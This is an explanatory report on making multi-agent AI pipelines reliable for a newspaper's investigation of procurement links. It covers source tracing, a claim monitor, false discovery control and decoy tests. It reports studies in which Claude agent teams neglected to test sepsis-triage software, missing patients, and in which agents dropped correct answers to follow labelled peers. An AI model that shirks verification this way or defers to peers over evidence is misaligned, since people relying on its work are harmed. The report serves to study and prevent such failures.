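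*LaunderBench* always shows which page cites which, but real websites often do not. Bara cites experiments in which varied wording let copied passages get past filters for near-duplicates. A team can use dates and quotations to work out who copied whom, but will sometimes be wrong. For such cases, *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule that counts two claims as independent only if each has a known origin and they share none. Under this rule, a page with no traceable source adds no independent support, even if its author did original reporting.

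The record should describe the quality of the sources as well as their number, because two independent sources can both be wrong, and one marriage register may be enough to prove a family link. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, found that existing systems often log their sources but seldom connect them to individual claims and follow them from agent to agent.

### Checking the claim against the material

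Source tracing identifies where a claim came from. Another check is to see whether any document is enough to establish the claim. A wedding announcement that names a board member and a director establishes a link between them, while a photograph from a trade fair only makes one plausible.

A monitor from the social media experiment makes this distinction. GPT-4.1 mini classifies each post by whether it would establish the claim if accurate, only makes the claim plausible, counts against it or is irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote a claim that no single post would establish. In one feed, posts placed a police officer near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had established.

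The test used 158 rumours and 80 non-rumours, all with posts arranged to be persuasive. Telling four models what the monitor had found made their decisions more accurate by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Some of this gain could come from rejecting more claims of both kinds, since rejecting every claim would have been right 66% of the time. But the monitor's alarm was somewhat informative, because rejecting only the flagged claims would have been right at least 74% of the time. The alarm went off for 144 of the rumours and could not go off for the 31 non-rumours that a single post established.

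Of the claims that were not rumours, the remaining 49 (61%) had no such post, and the monitor could flag them too. It judges each post separately and never combines them. This is a serious limitation in link finding, where one document may show that a board member has a brother-in-law and another that the brother-in-law owns a construction firm. A flagged link should therefore be sent back for more work instead of being deleted.

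### Permission to find nothing

In Ishikawa and colleagues' study, models recognised random numbers as random far more often when the prompt allowed that answer. The newspaper can make the same change by adding "no link found" as an allowed answer in its analysts' instructions. Nobody seems to have measured how this change affects false links between people.

The risk is that agents will choose this answer too often. *LaunderBench* shows how to detect this, because its matched sets test whether a model also rejects good evidence. When Jiao and colleagues had the four cheaper models write summaries that stated how well supported each claim was, false acceptances were also eliminated, but the models accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported claims. A fixed label avoided this loss, which apparently occurred because the models' prose added unnecessary qualifications.

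### Hiding who said what

Agents give an answer more weight when they know that a colleague proposed it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) extended their earlier model of debate to describe this in *When Identity Skews Debate*. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on a colleague's. If it adds 1 to each after the exchange, it keeps its own answer with probability 4/7, or 57%. If it adds 1 to its own and 3 to its colleague's, the probability falls to 4/9, or 44%, even though it has heard no better argument.

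One safeguard is to show each agent the previous answers without saying which one is its own. A test of this covered five models and four sets of questions, with each agent reading one other agent's answer. When the answers were labelled, the labels made models favour the other agent's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When Qwen2.5 32B disagreed with the other agent about a medical question, it adopted that agent's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%.

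Hiding the labels made the same model 64% less likely to drop a right answer for another agent's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to accept a correction. This is a better balance than most prompts achieve by telling agents to think independently or reflect. Those prompts tend to reduce both kinds of change or help only some models.

An even split makes sense here because the agents were copies of one model and so equally reliable. In a mixed team, hiding names could also hide which answers came from the stronger model, which agents would have good reason to trust more. Choi and colleagues removed only the labels for "self" and "peer", not job titles, and tested only on quiz questions. An open-source team that tries this should remove the agents' names from the discussion but keep the names of the documents' authors, since those are part of the evidence.

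### How strict to be with 19,900 pairs

Some links rest on a coincidence, such as two people attending many of the same events. Statisticians measure how surprising a coincidence is with a p-value, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if there is no link. The newspaper could calculate one by shuffling the attendance lists many times and counting how often two people share at least as many events.

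With 19,900 pairs, even very surprising coincidences will occur by chance. Bonferroni's rule deals with this by dividing the acceptable risk among the comparisons. For a 5% chance of reporting any false link at all:

limit for each pair = 0.05 / 19,900 = 0.0000025

The newspaper would need about 400,000 shuffles just to measure a p-value that small, and it would miss most real links. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule is gentler because it accepts some false links and limits their share of the report. This share, averaged over many investigations, is the false discovery rate:

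false discovery rate = average of (false links reported / all links reported)

To keep it at or below 5%, the newspaper ranks the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest. The limit for the pair in position *k* is *k* × 0.05 / 19,900. The newspaper finds the last pair that meets its limit and reports that pair and every pair above it. Here is an example in millionths, in which all the later pairs miss their limits:

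| Position | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 12.6 | 2.5 |

Bonferroni's rule selects only the first pair. Benjamini-Hochberg selects the first four. It includes the third, which misses its own limit, because the fourth meets its limit.

The rule requires all the p-values at once, but agents often test ideas one after another. Other methods set the limit for each new test based on earlier results. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that builds in one of these methods, so that an agent cannot run a test without using up some of its allowance. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of discoveries were false when every test used the usual 5% limit, compared with about 1%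 under the stricter method.

These methods guard only against chance coincidences. If the shuffling assumes that everyone in the region is equally likely to attend a construction trade fair, much of the building industry will have tiny p-values. These people do meet more often than chance predicts, but for the innocent reason that they work in the same trade. The newspaper would have to shuffle attendance among people in the same trade, and even then a small p-value would not show that a meeting was improper.

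### Agents that try to refute a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, had agents produce the p-values themselves. Their system, POPPER, takes its name from Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute claims. The agents actually try to refute the claim that there is *no* relation, in four steps:

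1. One agent works out something that should be true if there is no relation, and designs a test of it. It sees the names of the columns in a database but not the data.
2. A model rejects the test if it has too little to do with the hypothesis.
3. Another agent writes and runs code that produces a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, and otherwise tries another test until it runs out of attempts.

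An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no relation. It works like a bet that a relation exists, which starts with $1 and has no expected profit if there is none. In that case, the bet has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, however many tests the agents run and whenever they stop. POPPER converts a p-value, p, into an e-value with the formula e = *κ* × p^(*κ* − 1), where *κ* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *κ* = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√p.

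In one example, the agents tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signal in the immune system. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the stake to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.7. The third test failed, which seems to have halved the stake again. The fourth gave 0.00047 and raised it to about 31, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

To measure false acceptances, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their databases, which destroyed any real relations. The target was a rate of 10% or less. The table gives the range across three sets of hypotheses, two from biology and one from several fields.

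| Method | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13–34% | 61–90% |
| Same tests, combined by an older method (Fisher's) | 17–31% | 65–80% |
| A model estimates the strength of the evidence | 2–18% | 19–43% |

The last row is a reason not to rely on a model's own estimate of how strong its evidence is. The guarantee also depends on the agents designing valid tests. Most of these results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set. Nine human experts made about as many errors as POPPER on one of the biology sets but took almost ten times as long.

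POPPER limits the risk for each hypothesis separately. If the newspaper ran it on every pair, a 10% error rate would still allow about 1,988 false links among the 19,880 unlinked pairs. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that search for patterns in other AI models' behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English. Several methods that relied on the agents' own judgement had false discovery rates between about 40% and 95%.

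Madras and colleagues then applied a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule for e-values, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The rate fell to around the target, but the agents also lost 36% of their true discoveries on average. A new method that adjusts to the number of hypotheses tested recovered some of them.

The version for e-values, unlike the ordinary rule, holds however the pairs depend on one another, which is useful when one article affects hundreds of them. But it requires much stronger evidence. To report 20 of 19,900 pairs at a 10% rate, the twentieth-largest e-value must be at least 19,900 / (0.1 × 20) = 9,950. With the basic method, a single test would need a p-value of about 0.000003 to reach that, even with the best choice of *κ*, compared with 0.0001 under the ordinary rule.

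Neither system transfers easily to open-source work. Madras and colleagues could confirm a pattern by asking the model another 100 questions, but a newspaper investigating last year's trade fair can't repeat the event to get new data. An agent that notices a coincidence in a photograph also can't fairly test it on the same photograph. The newspaper would have to set aside some records that no agent has read, such as company filings, and use them only for testing.

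### The blank test

A team can estimate its own false-link rate by including cases with no links, as Huang and colleagues did with their shuffled columns. The newspaper could add 100 decoys, who would be people from a distant region with no connection to the procurement board. Their names and documents would have the same format as the rest. Pairing each decoy with each of the 200 real names gives 20,000 pairs that should have no link.

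Suppose a single agent reports 200 links to decoys and 218 links among the real names. Its false-link rate is about 200/20,000, or 1%, so about 199 of the 218 links are probably false and about 19 are real. The newspaper learns this without checking any of the links. If it then runs the team on the same files and the team reports 60 links to decoys, the team's false-link rate is 0.3%.

Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a multi-agent system with suitable baselines and testing it in stages before it can do much harm. A single agent is the obvious baseline here.

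Some decoys should share a surname, a type of job or an event with the real people, or the false-link rate will look too low. The newspaper should also plant some links it has already confirmed, to see how many real links the team misses.

### One agent in charge of the evidence

Everyone on a team may assume that somebody else has checked the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams of Claude models. In one task, a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data it had.

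Software written by the teams usually caught fewer cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. (Anthropic has since released newer models.)

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of the agents' work. Teams tested the assembled program less often than single agents, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice it. Across all five models, these three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. This explanation fitted less well for a second task, recommending news articles.

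Putting one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file, helped most. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and by 32 points if that programmer also wrote a document of safety requirements. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably help either.

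A reviewer could approve one part of the program or send it back, but the safety lead had to make the finished program work and could fix it directly. This probably explains the difference and suggests that the newspaper should appoint an evidence lead. Without one, the analysts will be responsible for their documents and the report writer for the prose, but nobody will be responsible for whether the photograph supports the accusation.

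The result does not show that a lead improves a team's judgement. Software that treated every patient would have caught every case, so a team could raise its score just by becoming more cautious. The document seems to have worked this way, because it raised the score without making the agents test more. An evidence lead might likewise just delete more links, including real ones, and nobody has tried a lead on open-source analysis.

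### A worked pipeline

The newspaper could combine these measures as follows:

1. Reporters add the decoys and the confirmed links to the files without marking them, and set some records aside.
2. Two analysts on different models, which removes some shared errors, read each batch separately. Each records its verdict and the passages behind it, and may answer "no link found".
3. The strongest available model traces every passage to its origin and fills in a fixed field with the number and quality of the origins.
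4. A checker marks each link as established by a document or only made plausible.
5. The analysts exchange documents and facts, with the agents' names removed, and may revise their verdicts. The coordinator keeps the first verdicts too. It ignores stated confidence, which helps only if confident agents are more often right.
6. Links that rest on a coincidence must pass a test on the records set aside, with a Benjamini-Hochberg limit.
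7. The evidence lead reads each remaining link with its documents, looks for innocent explanations (the most promising part of ACH), and keeps, deletes or returns it.
8. The report writer receives the links with their fields. A program rejects any sentence whose status, source or evidence differs from the record.
9. A reporter investigates each link before publication.

The check in step 8, adapted from *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), compares what an agent passes on with what it received. It would stop "may know each other" from becoming "associates", but it does not test whether the original record was right.

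Suppose four links enter this pipeline. The first is the trade fair photograph, which several analysts find suspicious. In step 4, the checker marks this link as only plausible. It fails in step 6 because the unread records show that the two people meet no more often than others in their trade.

The second is the rival firm's allegation that the board member leaked the budget, which appears on two news sites. Both analysts accept it, and the checker passes it because the articles state it outright. But the tracer has already traced both articles to the rival in step 3, so the report may present it only as one competitor's allegation. If the second site had hidden where it got the story, the tracer might have counted two sources, and the false link could have passed the safeguards.

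The third link is real, because a board member's brother-in-law owns one of the firms. No single document states this, so the checker flags it. The evidence lead combines the marriage record with the company register and keeps the link. A pipeline that automatically deleted flagged links would have lost it.

The fourth link looks just like the third. A marriage record names another board member's brother-in-law, and the company register lists an owner with the same name. They are different people, but every agent naturally infers that they are the same man. Both documents are genuine and have separate origins, and no coincidence test applies. The link passes steps 2 to 8, and the newspaper discovers the error only if a reporter compares the two men's dates of birth or telephones them. Decoys with common names might have shown the newspaper that its agents make this kind of mistake, but not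 that they had made it here.

Nobody has tested this combination. Its safeguards could also remove too many real links. If five of the steps each keep 90% of the real links, only about 59% remain at the end, or about 12 of the original 20. The newspaper could detect such a loss by tracking the confirmed links planted in step 1 and seeing which step removed them.
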